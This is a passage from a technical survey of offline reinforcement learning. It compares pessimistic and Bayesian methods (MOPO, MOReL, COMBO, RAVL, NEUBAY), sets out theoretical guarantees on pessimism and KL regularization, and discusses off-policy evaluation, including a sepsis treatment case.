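The true return of π̂ is at least its penalized return, which is at least the penalized return of π. The penalized return of π is at most 2λε(π) below J(π). The penalty accounts for λε(π) of this bound, and the other λε(π) is there because the model may underestimate the return of π. The policy MOPO learns therefore has a return close to or above that of any policy that stays where the model is accurate, even one that uses actions missing from the data.

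The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 and no return can exceed 100. The possible loss is 19.8 if u is 0.001 at every step, but it rises to 198 if u is 0.01, and the bound then gives no information.

The algorithm departs from the theorem in a more serious way. The proof assumes that u is never smaller than the model's true error, even in regions with no data to check it. MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, an estimate that Yu and colleagues acknowledge "lacks theoretical guarantees". The networks learned to predict standard deviations from recorded transitions, so the estimate for an unseen action is itself an extrapolation. The researchers also chose λ by testing different values.

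They tested the heuristic on two ordinary datasets and on two tasks that require new behavior. In the "jump" task, the data come from a HalfCheetah agent learning to run, but the new rewards favor jumping as high as possible. In the "angle" task, the data come from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, but the new rewards favor running at a 30-degree angle.

| Average return | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | Jump | Angle |
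|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Penalty based on disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Penalty based on the true model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |
| No penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference on the HalfCheetah data but was essential on the new tasks. The heuristic did almost as well as the true error, which is available only in a simulator. MOPO also exceeded the best recorded returns on both new tasks (1,809 and 2,312). But it did not generalize as well when the required angle was 60 degrees, where its average return was 841, well below the best recorded return of 1,954.

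### MOReL: ending the episode

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the model, an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

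As the dataset grows, α approaches zero. If the algorithm also finds the best policy in its pessimistic model, the remaining shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

2R/(1 − γ) · E( γᵀ )

where rewards lie between −R and R, and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. The bound is 73 if the best policy needs an unknown action after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it needs one after 500. In the worst case, no offline method can do much better than this.

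MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy cross a short uncertain stretch to reach familiar states with high rewards. MOReL doesn't allow this, but it never has to estimate what happens after an unknown action. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) cite this as the reason MOReL can use imagined trajectories of up to 500 steps despite severe model errors.

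Kidambi and colleagues compared the policies' returns in the pessimistic model with their real returns during training. The two rose together, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real one. Performance still depended heavily on the quality of the data. For the four-legged robot, the final return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from an untrained one.

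### COMBO: lowering values without measuring uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, combined a learned model with CQL's penalty. Training lowers the values of imagined state-action pairs instead of unseen actions in recorded states, and the backups use both recorded and imagined transitions. If the Q-function is a table, the minimum is

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( ρ(s, a) − d(s, a) ) / m(s, a)

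Here α is again the strength of the penalty, ρ is the pair's share of the imagined data, d its share of the recorded data and m its share of the mixture. If the mixture contains equal parts of both, a pair that occurs only in the imagined data loses 2α, one that occurs only in the recorded data gains 2α, and one that is equally common in both keeps its value. When values are stored in a table, CQL would lower an unseen action's value without limit, whereas COMBO's penalty has a limit because the model supplies a target for the imagined pairs.

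With a large enough α, COMBO provably does not overestimate a policy's average value over the starting states, although it may overestimate the values of individual states. Yu and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates are too unreliable to use as penalties. On the jump and angle tasks, MOPO's measure of uncertainty predicted the model's true error poorly.

COMBO outperformed MOPO on both tasks, with returns of 5,309 and 2,777. But unreliable uncertainty estimates may not explain COMBO's lead on the jump task, because MOPO's return there did not improve when the penalty used the true model error. In a third task, the data showed a robot arm opening a door, and the new goal was to close it. COMBO succeeded in 98 percent of attempts, MOPO in 66 percent, MOReL in 43 percent and CQL in 37 percent.

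The next table averages the scores published in 2020 and 2021 for the three simulated bodies.

| Average D4RL score | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 21.2 |
| Medium | 68.5 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Medium-replay | 42.5 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Medium-expert | 90.7 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 101.5 |
| All 12 datasets | 54.9 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 66.8 |

All three model-based methods outperformed CQL on the random and medium-replay data, which contain the most varied actions. MOPO did poorly on the medium data, and its developers suspect that a model cannot generalize well from so few kinds of action. COMBO did not have this weakness. Its developers also selected its settings without running policies in the simulator, while MOPO's developers chose theirs by final performance.

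These scores understate what MOPO can do. In a more recent comparison on the same 12 kinds of data, Ni and colleagues list an average of 70.3 for MOPO, nearly twice the original figure. So part of the early gap between the methods probably came from implementation details and dataset versions.

### What happens with a perfect model

If model errors were the main problem, a better model should improve the results. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so penalties like MOPO's become zero. The table shows the results for MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, and for RAVL, the researchers' own method. Each figure is an average over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert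 datasets.

| Average score | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's policies for Walker2d were hardly better than random. On Hopper, they failed with two datasets and scored 71.5 with the third. Scores dropped much less on HalfCheetah.

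The cause is the length of the imagined trajectories. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most one meter per step, the recorded positions run from 0 to 10 meters, and each imagined trajectory has five steps. The robot can reach 15 meters only by starting at 10 and moving forward a full meter at every step, so it arrives there on the last step. The algorithm uses the estimated value of that position as a target for the step before, but training never updates this estimate because no imagined transition starts there.

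Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at the last step of an imagined trajectory but no policy can reach it earlier. Model-based methods seemed to have solved the problem of unseen actions because the imagined data let the policy try any action in earlier states, but no action is tried in edge-of-reach states. If the network overestimates the value of such a state by 100, a five-step trajectory carries about 95 of that error back to its starting state when γ is 0.99. The policy then learns to head for edge-of-reach states, which makes the algorithm use the overestimated values more often.

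The researchers confirmed this explanation in a small two-dimensional world with known dynamics. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the policy began to ignore the rewards and move toward an arbitrary point at the edge. Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although this changed the values of only 0.4 percent of the states used in training.

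Values also exploded with a learned model when the penalty was removed. On medium-expert Walker2d data, the Q-values rose above 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, a return of that size would require a reward of about 10⁸ at every step, but the rewards in the imagined trajectories stayed below 10 and averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. The error therefore came from bootstrapping, not from the policy exploiting enormous rewards predicted by the model.

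Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties mostly work by accident, because models tend to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to be. The evidence for this link is only moderate. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49 on three datasets.

Their experiment also does not cover every method equally well. COMBO's penalty does not depend on uncertainty, so it would not vanish with a perfect model. MOReL's penalty would vanish, but its much longer trajectories make the values at the edge less important.

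### RAVL: pessimism about values at the edge

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty on model uncertainty. Like EDAC, it trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, to differ from each other and uses their lowest estimate in its targets. EDAC trains its critics on recorded actions but uses them to evaluate the policy's actions, so their estimates differ whenever the policy departs from the data. RAVL instead trains its critics mostly on the policy's own actions in model-generated rollouts, so their estimates differ mainly for states they were never trained to evaluate, such as those reached only at the last step of a rollout. The policy is therefore freer to choose actions that the behavior policy did not take.

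RAVL scored about as high with the true dynamics as with a learned model, although the researchers retuned the diversity term for the true dynamics. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched MOBILE and needed about 70 percent less training time on most datasets.

Dropping the uncertainty penalty worked because models of these simulated bodies are very accurate over a few steps. Sims and colleagues expect some other environments to need protection against both problems. In their tests with camera images, keeping a penalty on model uncertainty improved performance. A model trained on incomplete hospital records would probably have much larger errors.

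### Averaging over plausible models

RAVL, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO are all pessimistic. Ni and colleagues question whether pessimism is necessary. Their Bayesian method, NEUBAY, which they presented at ICML 2026, maximizes a policy's average return over the many environment models that are consistent with the data. A fully pessimistic method would maximize the return under the worst of these models.

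The researchers illustrate the difference with a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines, or "arms", repeated 100 times. Arm A pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains only pulls of arm A, so it gives no information about how often arm B pays. The researchers trained an ensemble to predict the average payment of each arm. Its members made similar predictions for arm A, but their predictions for arm B differed by about ten times as much.

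Suppose the ensemble predicts an average reward of 0.5 for each arm, with a disagreement of 0.03 for A and 0.3 for B. Subtracting the disagreement leaves 0.47 for A and 0.2 for B. A penalized agent therefore always pulls A, earns about 50 in total, and never tests whether B is better.

A Bayesian agent remembers the results of its earlier pulls, so it can try B for a while and then settle on the arm that seems better. Suppose it tries B ten times and then chooses correctly. If B pays 90 percent of the time, the agent earns about 90. If B pays only 10 percent of the time, it earns 1 from B and 45 from A, which is 4 less than the penalized agent. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment, with a large gain when B was better and a small loss when it was worse.

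NEUBAY represents the plausible models with an ensemble of 100 networks. It generates each imagined trajectory with a single network drawn at random. The policy receives the whole history of states, actions and rewards, so it can learn to infer which kind of environment it is in and adapt.

### Why long trajectories reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to limit errors in the values at the end of an imagined trajectory. It uses longer trajectories. After H imagined steps, repeated backups give the first state and action the target

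r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ · r_(H−1) + γᴴ · Q(last state, next action)

With γ = 0.99, the final estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Long trajectories replace most of the bootstrapped value with rewards that the model predicts, but they also give the model's errors more time to accumulate.

NEUBAY controls these errors in two ways. It stops a trajectory when the disagreement between the networks exceeds the largest disagreement found in the dataset. MOReL would impose a large penalty at this point, but NEUBAY uses its current value estimate. NEUBAY also adds layer normalization to the model, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In a HalfCheetah test without layer normalization, the predicted states began to grow uncontrollably after about ten steps.

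In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a quarter of the trajectories lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When the researchers stopped trajectories earlier by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The value estimates in the failed runs were far too high, which fits the explanation of Sims and colleagues. The researchers did not retune NEUBAY's other settings for shorter trajectories, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of stopping early.

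### When pessimism still wins

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. NeoRL, one of their benchmarks, uses the same three bodies as D4RL, but its data comes from more predictable policies. The table compares NEUBAY with the best other method in each group, considering only model-based methods in the last two rows.

| Average score | NEUBAY | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
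| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these leads were statistically significant. It did best when the data covered a moderate range of behavior, where it was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets. It was among the best on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality data, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data and a narrow range of behavior. The researchers chose two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which is also common for competing methods.

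Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY helped most on some of the narrow datasets. It raised the score on medium Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8, and on human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen from 20.8 to 35.9. It also raised the score on random Hopper data from 24.5 to 48.2. Each of these gains required a different penalty strength. A strong penalty lowered scores on average, and in AntMaze even the weakest penalty lowered the average over four tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

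Pessimism can work with long simulated trajectories. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs well with an uncertainty penalty. Without a strong penalty, its performance can decline when the trajectories become too long.

Adapting during use also mattered less on the locomotion tasks than one would expect from the bandit. When Ni and colleagues gave the policy only the current state, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. But in AntMaze, it fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

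Adaptation carries a risk that average scores do not capture. To find out whether an unseen action is good, the policy has to take it in the real environment. A bad trial on a slot machine wastes only one pull, but in intensive care it could kill a patient. A Bayesian policy takes such harm into account if some of its models predict it. But if clinicians have always avoided a dangerous treatment, the records contain no examples of the harm, and all the models may miss it. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

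## What pessimism can and cannot guarantee

A Bayesian policy can try an uncertain action and switch to another if it turns out badly. If no such trial is possible, the choice has to be based on the records alone. Suppose arm A of a slot machine paid 0.6 on average over 1,000 recorded pulls, and arm B paid 1.0 on average over 2. A *greedy* rule picks B because it has the higher average. A pessimistic rule might first subtract 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of pulls. That leaves 0.57 for A and 0.29 for B, so the rule picks A.

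The reduced average is a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the true average is unlikely to fall below. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) subtract √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ) for payments between 0 and 1, where K is the number of arms and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails for at least one arm. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 1.48/√n.

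The greedy rule can fail even when the data are mostly good. Suppose 910 of 1,000 records come from the best arm, which always pays 0.5. The other 90 records come from 90 different arms, each of which pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. At least one of these arms almost certainly paid 1, so the greedy rule picks one that did and loses 0.25 per pull on average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a larger dataset does not prevent this in general. For any dataset of 500 or more records, there is a problem in which the best arm supplies about 91 percent of the data and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3.

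### Three parts of the shortfall

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the shortfall of a learned policy into three parts. For a single choice between arms, let a* be the best arm, â the chosen one, Q the true values and Q̂ the estimates. Then

shortfall = ( Q̂(â) − Q(â) ) + ( Q(a*) − Q̂(a*) ) + ( Q̂(a*) − Q̂(â) )

The first part, *spurious correlation*, is the overestimate of the chosen arm. The second, *intrinsic uncertainty*, is the underestimate of the best arm. The third, *optimization error*, is zero or negative whenever the policy picks the arm with the highest estimate.

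If A's true value is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, the greedy rule's shortfall is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because it overestimates B and chooses it. This is the maximization bias again, since the greedy rule tends to choose arms whose errors are large and positive.

In a task with many steps, each part becomes a sum over the steps. The first sum follows the learned policy and the other two follow the best policy. Now suppose the algorithm subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from each estimate, and that with high probability Γ is at least as large as the error of a backup for every state and action. The chosen actions are then never overestimated, so the first part cannot be positive. What remains is

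shortfall ≤ 2 · E( Σ Γ(sₜ, aₜ) ), where the sum follows the best policy

The bound has a factor of 2 because an estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. The bound does not depend on how uncertain the estimates are for actions the best policy never takes.

No method can remove the remaining part, because the data may contain too little information about the best policy. Jin and colleagues prove this for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. In these problems, their pessimistic algorithm matches the best possible worst-case performance, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

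However, the theorem requires a valid Γ. Counts provide one for slot machines, and a formula provides one for the linear case. For neural networks, the usual substitutes, such as disagreement within an ensemble, are not guaranteed to be valid.

### Covering one good policy

The theory measures coverage with the concentrability coefficient. For a single policy, this is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. If a policy spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 percent of the data, its coefficient is at least 5.

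Guarantees for methods without pessimism usually require a small coefficient for every policy. Hospital records would not meet this requirement if clinicians almost never gave vasopressin in mild shock, because some conceivable policy always gives it there, even if no sensible one does. A pessimistic method needs only the best policy's coefficient, which Rashidinejad and colleagues write as C*, to be small. If the data do not cover the best policy, the method can still compete with any policy they do cover.

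For N records of slot machine pulls, the expected loss of the lower-confidence-bound rule is at most about √(C* · ln(2NK)/N). In a sequential task with S states, the bound is about

√( S · C* / ( (1 − γ)⁵ · N ) )

leaving aside constants and logarithms. This can be a very weak promise. With 100 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, it takes 2 trillion records to guarantee a shortfall of 1 when the highest possible return is 100. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no method could guarantee this in general with fewer than about 100 million, and later pessimistic methods come close to that limit.

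Pessimism isn't always the best rule, even when coverage is good. If the best arm supplies more than half the data, an alternative is to pick the arm with the most pulls. With a share of 80 percent and 100 records, the expected loss of this alternative is at most 2 in 10 billion, while the bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only as 1/√N. But picking the most-pulled arm fails completely if the best arm's share is below half, and no single penalty strength is optimal in both situations. This limitation disappears in problems with at least two states and a single decision in each, where the pessimistic rule is close to optimal for every C* and improves automatically as the data get closer to an expert's choices.

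Subtracting a penalty at every state and action can also be more pessimistic than necessary. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism only at the starting state. For each policy, the algorithm considers every Q-function that fits the Bellman equation well on the data and takes the lowest value any of them gives the starting state. It then chooses the policy with the highest such value. The chosen policy is provably almost as good as any policy the data cover, for any function class that meets two conditions. Searching all these functions is impractical, so the paper also gives an efficient version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

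### Coverage is not enough

One of the two conditions is *realizability*, which means that for every policy, the class contains a good approximation to that policy's true values. The other is *completeness*, which means that the class also contains a good approximation to the Bellman backup of every function in it.

Completeness matters because random outcomes make it hard to recognize a correct Q-function. Suppose a drug leads equally often to recovery, worth 100, and to no improvement, worth 0. The drug's correct value is 50, which is always 50 away from the target, so the average squared error is 2,500. A function that wrongly assigns 50 to both outcomes has an error of zero on the same transitions. Xie and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the smallest error that any function in the class achieves against the same targets. For the correct function, this smallest error is also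 2,500, so the corrected error is zero. The correction depends on completeness because it works only if the class contains the averaged backup.

Bellman completeness requires a function class to approximate the Bellman backup of every function in it. A larger network does not automatically meet this condition, since each function added to the class adds another backup to approximate. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 that without this condition, evaluating a policy can take a number of records that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if every policy's value is linear in known features and the data cover all the features well. In 2021, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that good coverage and realizability together are not enough in general, because the amount of data may have to grow with the number of states, which defeats the purpose of generalizing between them. These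 are worst cases, and real tasks may be much easier, but they rule out a general guarantee based only on coverage and a sufficiently flexible network.

### Optimistic rules can be minimax-optimal too

A rule is *minimax-optimal* if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss across problems. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied rules that score each arm by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the arm was pulled, and pick the arm with the highest score. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic. For fixed numbers of pulls, they found that a wide range of these rules, including pessimistic, greedy and optimistic ones, are minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

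In the example with 1,000 pulls of A and 2 of B, the pessimistic rule picks A even if B is really the better arm, while the optimistic rule picks B if it is worse but got lucky. These errors are about the same size, because two pulls give very little information about B.

Pessimism does badly when the best arm has few records, which makes its value hard for any method to estimate, whereas optimism can do badly even when the best arm has thousands of records. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that weights the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value, and this favors pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues get a similar result by considering only problems in which the data cover the best arm.

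The case for pessimism depends on where the data came from. Pessimism is reasonable if competent people made the recorded decisions, since good actions will then be common in the data, but the case for it is much weaker if nobody has yet tried the best action.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also shape a policy in ways unrelated to reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on the Hopper datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. These policies often did significantly better than both the behavior policy and behavior cloning, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept Hopper upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this. The researchers observed such effects with five offline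 methods, including IQL and CQL, on dozens of datasets.

Their explanation has two parts. First, pessimism gives a policy an incentive to stay within the data as long as possible. Suppose every reward is zero, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a value of −100 to anything beyond the data. A policy that leaves the data after 10 steps has an estimated value of about −90, and one that stays for 500 steps has a value of about −0.7. The policy that maximizes this estimate therefore stays within the data, even though the rewards contain no information. With negated rewards, it still stays only if the value assigned beyond the data is low enough to outweigh what it loses by staying.

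The second part is a bias in the data. A Hopper episode ends when the body falls, so long episodes show successful hopping. A policy therefore has to keep hopping to stay within the data in the long run.

Li and colleagues also built a grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recorded episodes ended early if the agent touched the lava, while the agent could stay at the key forever. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with each of the three false rewards. Behavior cloning failed because it copies one action at a time and can follow a truncated episode to where its data end.

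A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximizing the reward in the dataset without leaving the support of the data. The researchers call the data *positively biased* if every good solution to this problem also has a high true return. A policy can do well if either the rewards are correct or the data are positively biased.

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method uses the rewards well. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on false rewards and comparing the scores to measure how much the true rewards contribute. They note that more varied data can make a method more sensitive to errors in the reward, because more policies can then stay within the data.

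The bias can also favor the wrong actions, and then even correct rewards may lead to bad behavior. Hospital records are a less favorable case than Hopper because a stay ends in either discharge or death, so a long record is not a sign of success.

### When a KL penalty replaces explicit pessimism

A KL penalty also keeps a policy near the data, so a separate penalty for uncertainty may be unnecessary. Most recent theory on this question evaluates a policy by its *regularized objective*, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, often the behavior policy. A policy can nearly maximize this objective and still earn little reward, because a large β keeps even the policy that maximizes it close to the reference, which may perform poorly.

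The regularized objective is easier to optimize from limited data because it is nearly flat around its maximum. For a single decision, the loss from using a policy π instead of the optimum π* is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). Suppose two actions are equally good and equally common, and β = 1. If the reward estimate for one of them is 0.1 too high, the policy chooses it with probability 0.525 and loses 0.00125. An error of 0.01 makes the loss a hundred times smaller. With n records, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/n, whereas ordinary offline guarantees improve only as 1/√n.

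Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, showed that a pessimistic method achieves this faster rate for single decisions when the data cover only the optimal policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then found the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. With S states, K actions and a concentrability coefficient C, it is

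S·K·C/(βn) if β is above √(S·K·C/n), and √(S·K·C/n) if β is below it

A pessimistic method achieves both. With one state, ten actions, C = 2 and 10,000 records, the KL penalty no longer speeds up learning below a threshold of about 0.045.

Methods without pessimism can also reach the 1/n rate, but their guarantees contain a factor that is exponential in 1/β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL-regularized policy for a single decision is at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy to choose any given action. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy the method might produce to within this factor, which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1.

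It grows quickly in larger problems. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which each player has its own goal. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies Q-learning over H steps.

| Exponential factor without pessimism | Formula | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | e^(1/β) | 2.7 | 1.1 |
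| Game with 3 players | e^(3/β) | 20 | 1.3 |
| Q-learning over 10 steps | e^(10·11/β) | 6 × 10⁴⁷ | 60,000 |

Adding pessimism to the Q-learning algorithm removes the exponential factor from the bound, which still grows as H⁷. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the algorithms without pessimism need that much data.

In some settings, stronger data coverage replaces pessimism. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, reach the 1/n rate without pessimism in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The data must cover the equilibrium and every strategy that either player could switch to while the other keeps to the equilibrium.

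Changing the divergence also helps. Zhao and colleagues prove that certain penalties reach the 1/n rate without pessimism or coverage of the optimal policy. The chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of CQL, meets their condition. Suppose all actions are equally good, but the estimate for an action with probability 0.001 is too high by 1. With β = 0.1, this action's probability rises to 0.96 under a KL penalty but stays below 0.006 under a chi-squared penalty.

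With a KL penalty, leaving out pessimism can hurt performance substantially if β is small. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, constructs a problem in which the reference policy takes one main action half the time and spreads the other half over many rare ones. The main action leads to a permanent reward with probability 3/4, and each rare action does so with probability 1/2. The data contain each rare action about once. A method that uses its estimates without pessimism will often put at least half its probability on rare actions that happened to succeed, and its expected loss is at least 9 percent of the highest possible return. The loss of Liu's pessimistic method goes to zero as the data grow.

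The proof applies only when β is less than about 3 percent of the highest possible return, and this limit falls as the dataset grows. It is still unknown whether pessimism is ever necessary with a strong KL penalty. In Liu's simulations with a large β, the method without pessimism lost less than both pessimistic versions on problems where the data covered an important part of the best policy's path well.

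## Comparing methods and setting their strength without trials

Every remedy for extrapolation error has a setting that controls how far the policy may move from the data, such as Φ in BCQ, α in CQL and TD3+BC, or λ in MOPO. The best value differs between datasets, and a bad one can ruin the policy, as the scores for TD3+BC showed when its penalty became too weak.

One way to choose a setting is to train a policy with each candidate and keep the one with the highest return, but without trials those returns have to be estimated from the records. The policies differ mainly in how often they take unseen actions, and the records contain little information about where those actions lead. The estimates are therefore prone to the same extrapolation error that the setting is meant to control.

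### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation*, or FQE, trains a Q-function for an already trained policy π with ordinary Bellman backups, using the action that π chooses in each next state. The estimated return is the average Q-value of π's actions in the recorded starting states. Since π stays fixed, it cannot shift toward overestimated actions during training, but the targets still include estimated values of unseen actions.

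In the two-action example, the dataset contains only action a, and the network's estimate for b stays 1 above its estimate for a. FQE correctly assigns a value of 10 to the policy that always chooses a. For the policy that always chooses b, the estimates settle at 19 for a and 20 for b, so FQE ranks this policy higher even though it earns nothing.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each of several simulated tasks and ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true return. Two of their three algorithms, behavior cloning and a weighted form of it, kept the policy near the data. The third, D4PG, maximized its critic. On the humanoid tasks, the critics from training ranked D4PG's policies highest, although their true returns were the lowest. FQE greatly reduced this overestimation. Its ranking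 had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks for the two cloning algorithms, but the correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

FQE can therefore help to choose among cautious policies, but it is least reliable for deciding whether a bolder one would be better. It also has its own settings, such as network size. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that these must also be chosen carefully, and Paine and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

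### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* needs no Q-function. It averages the recorded returns, but gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

weight of an episode = product of π(a | s) / μ(a | s) over all its steps

estimated return = average of weight × recorded return

The estimate is correct on average if the behavior policy μ is known and has some chance of taking every action that π might take. Unseen actions violate this condition. In the two-action example, every recorded episode has a weight of 0 for the policy that always chooses b, so the estimate would be 0 even if the reward for b were 100.

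Long episodes cause problems even when the condition holds. Suppose a policy always picks a single action in each state, and clinicians picked the same one 70 percent of the time at each of 20 steps. Only 0.08 percent of the episodes match the policy throughout. Each of these has a weight of about 1,250 and the others have a weight of zero, so the result depends on a handful of patients. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of a common version can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps, and 2ᴴ is about a million for 20 steps.

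### A sepsis policy that nobody could try

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, encountered these problems when working with the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

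The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians usually treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the recorded treatments received low value estimates. The records contain almost no patients this ill who went untreated, so nothing in the data corrected higher estimates for withholding treatment.

The researchers could not run such a policy on patients, so they tried to evaluate one from the records. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80 percent of them and estimating its value on the rest. Survival counted as 100 and death as −100, with discounting, and on this scale the physicians' policy had a value of about 30.

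- **Plain importance weighting** gave estimates that varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of values.
- **A learned model of the patients** put the policy's value at about 70, although 50 would already mean that nobody died.
- **A combination of weighting and a model** put the learned policy somewhat above the physicians, but this apparent advantage disappeared in a version without the model.

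The estimates for the learned policy, random treatment and no treatment overlapped widely. The records were not enough to show reliably that the learned policy was better than current practice.

The recommendations also depended on the random starting point used to group patient states. In another test, the researchers sorted similar states into 100 clusters and repeated this from different starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26 percent of treatment choices. Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians whether the description of the patient omits anything important, because no statistical test can establish this.

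A more recent study, *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, also relied on retrospective estimates. These estimates suggested that a learned policy would significantly improve outcomes, especially for patients whose treatment it would change most. The records probably contain the fewest examples of the policy's choices for those same patients, and the policy still needs a prospective test.

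### How many trials a published score requires

Benchmark researchers can avoid this difficulty because they have a simulator. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers report results for the best settings. Some also select among training checkpoints. For example, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports its own method's score at the best checkpoint of each run.

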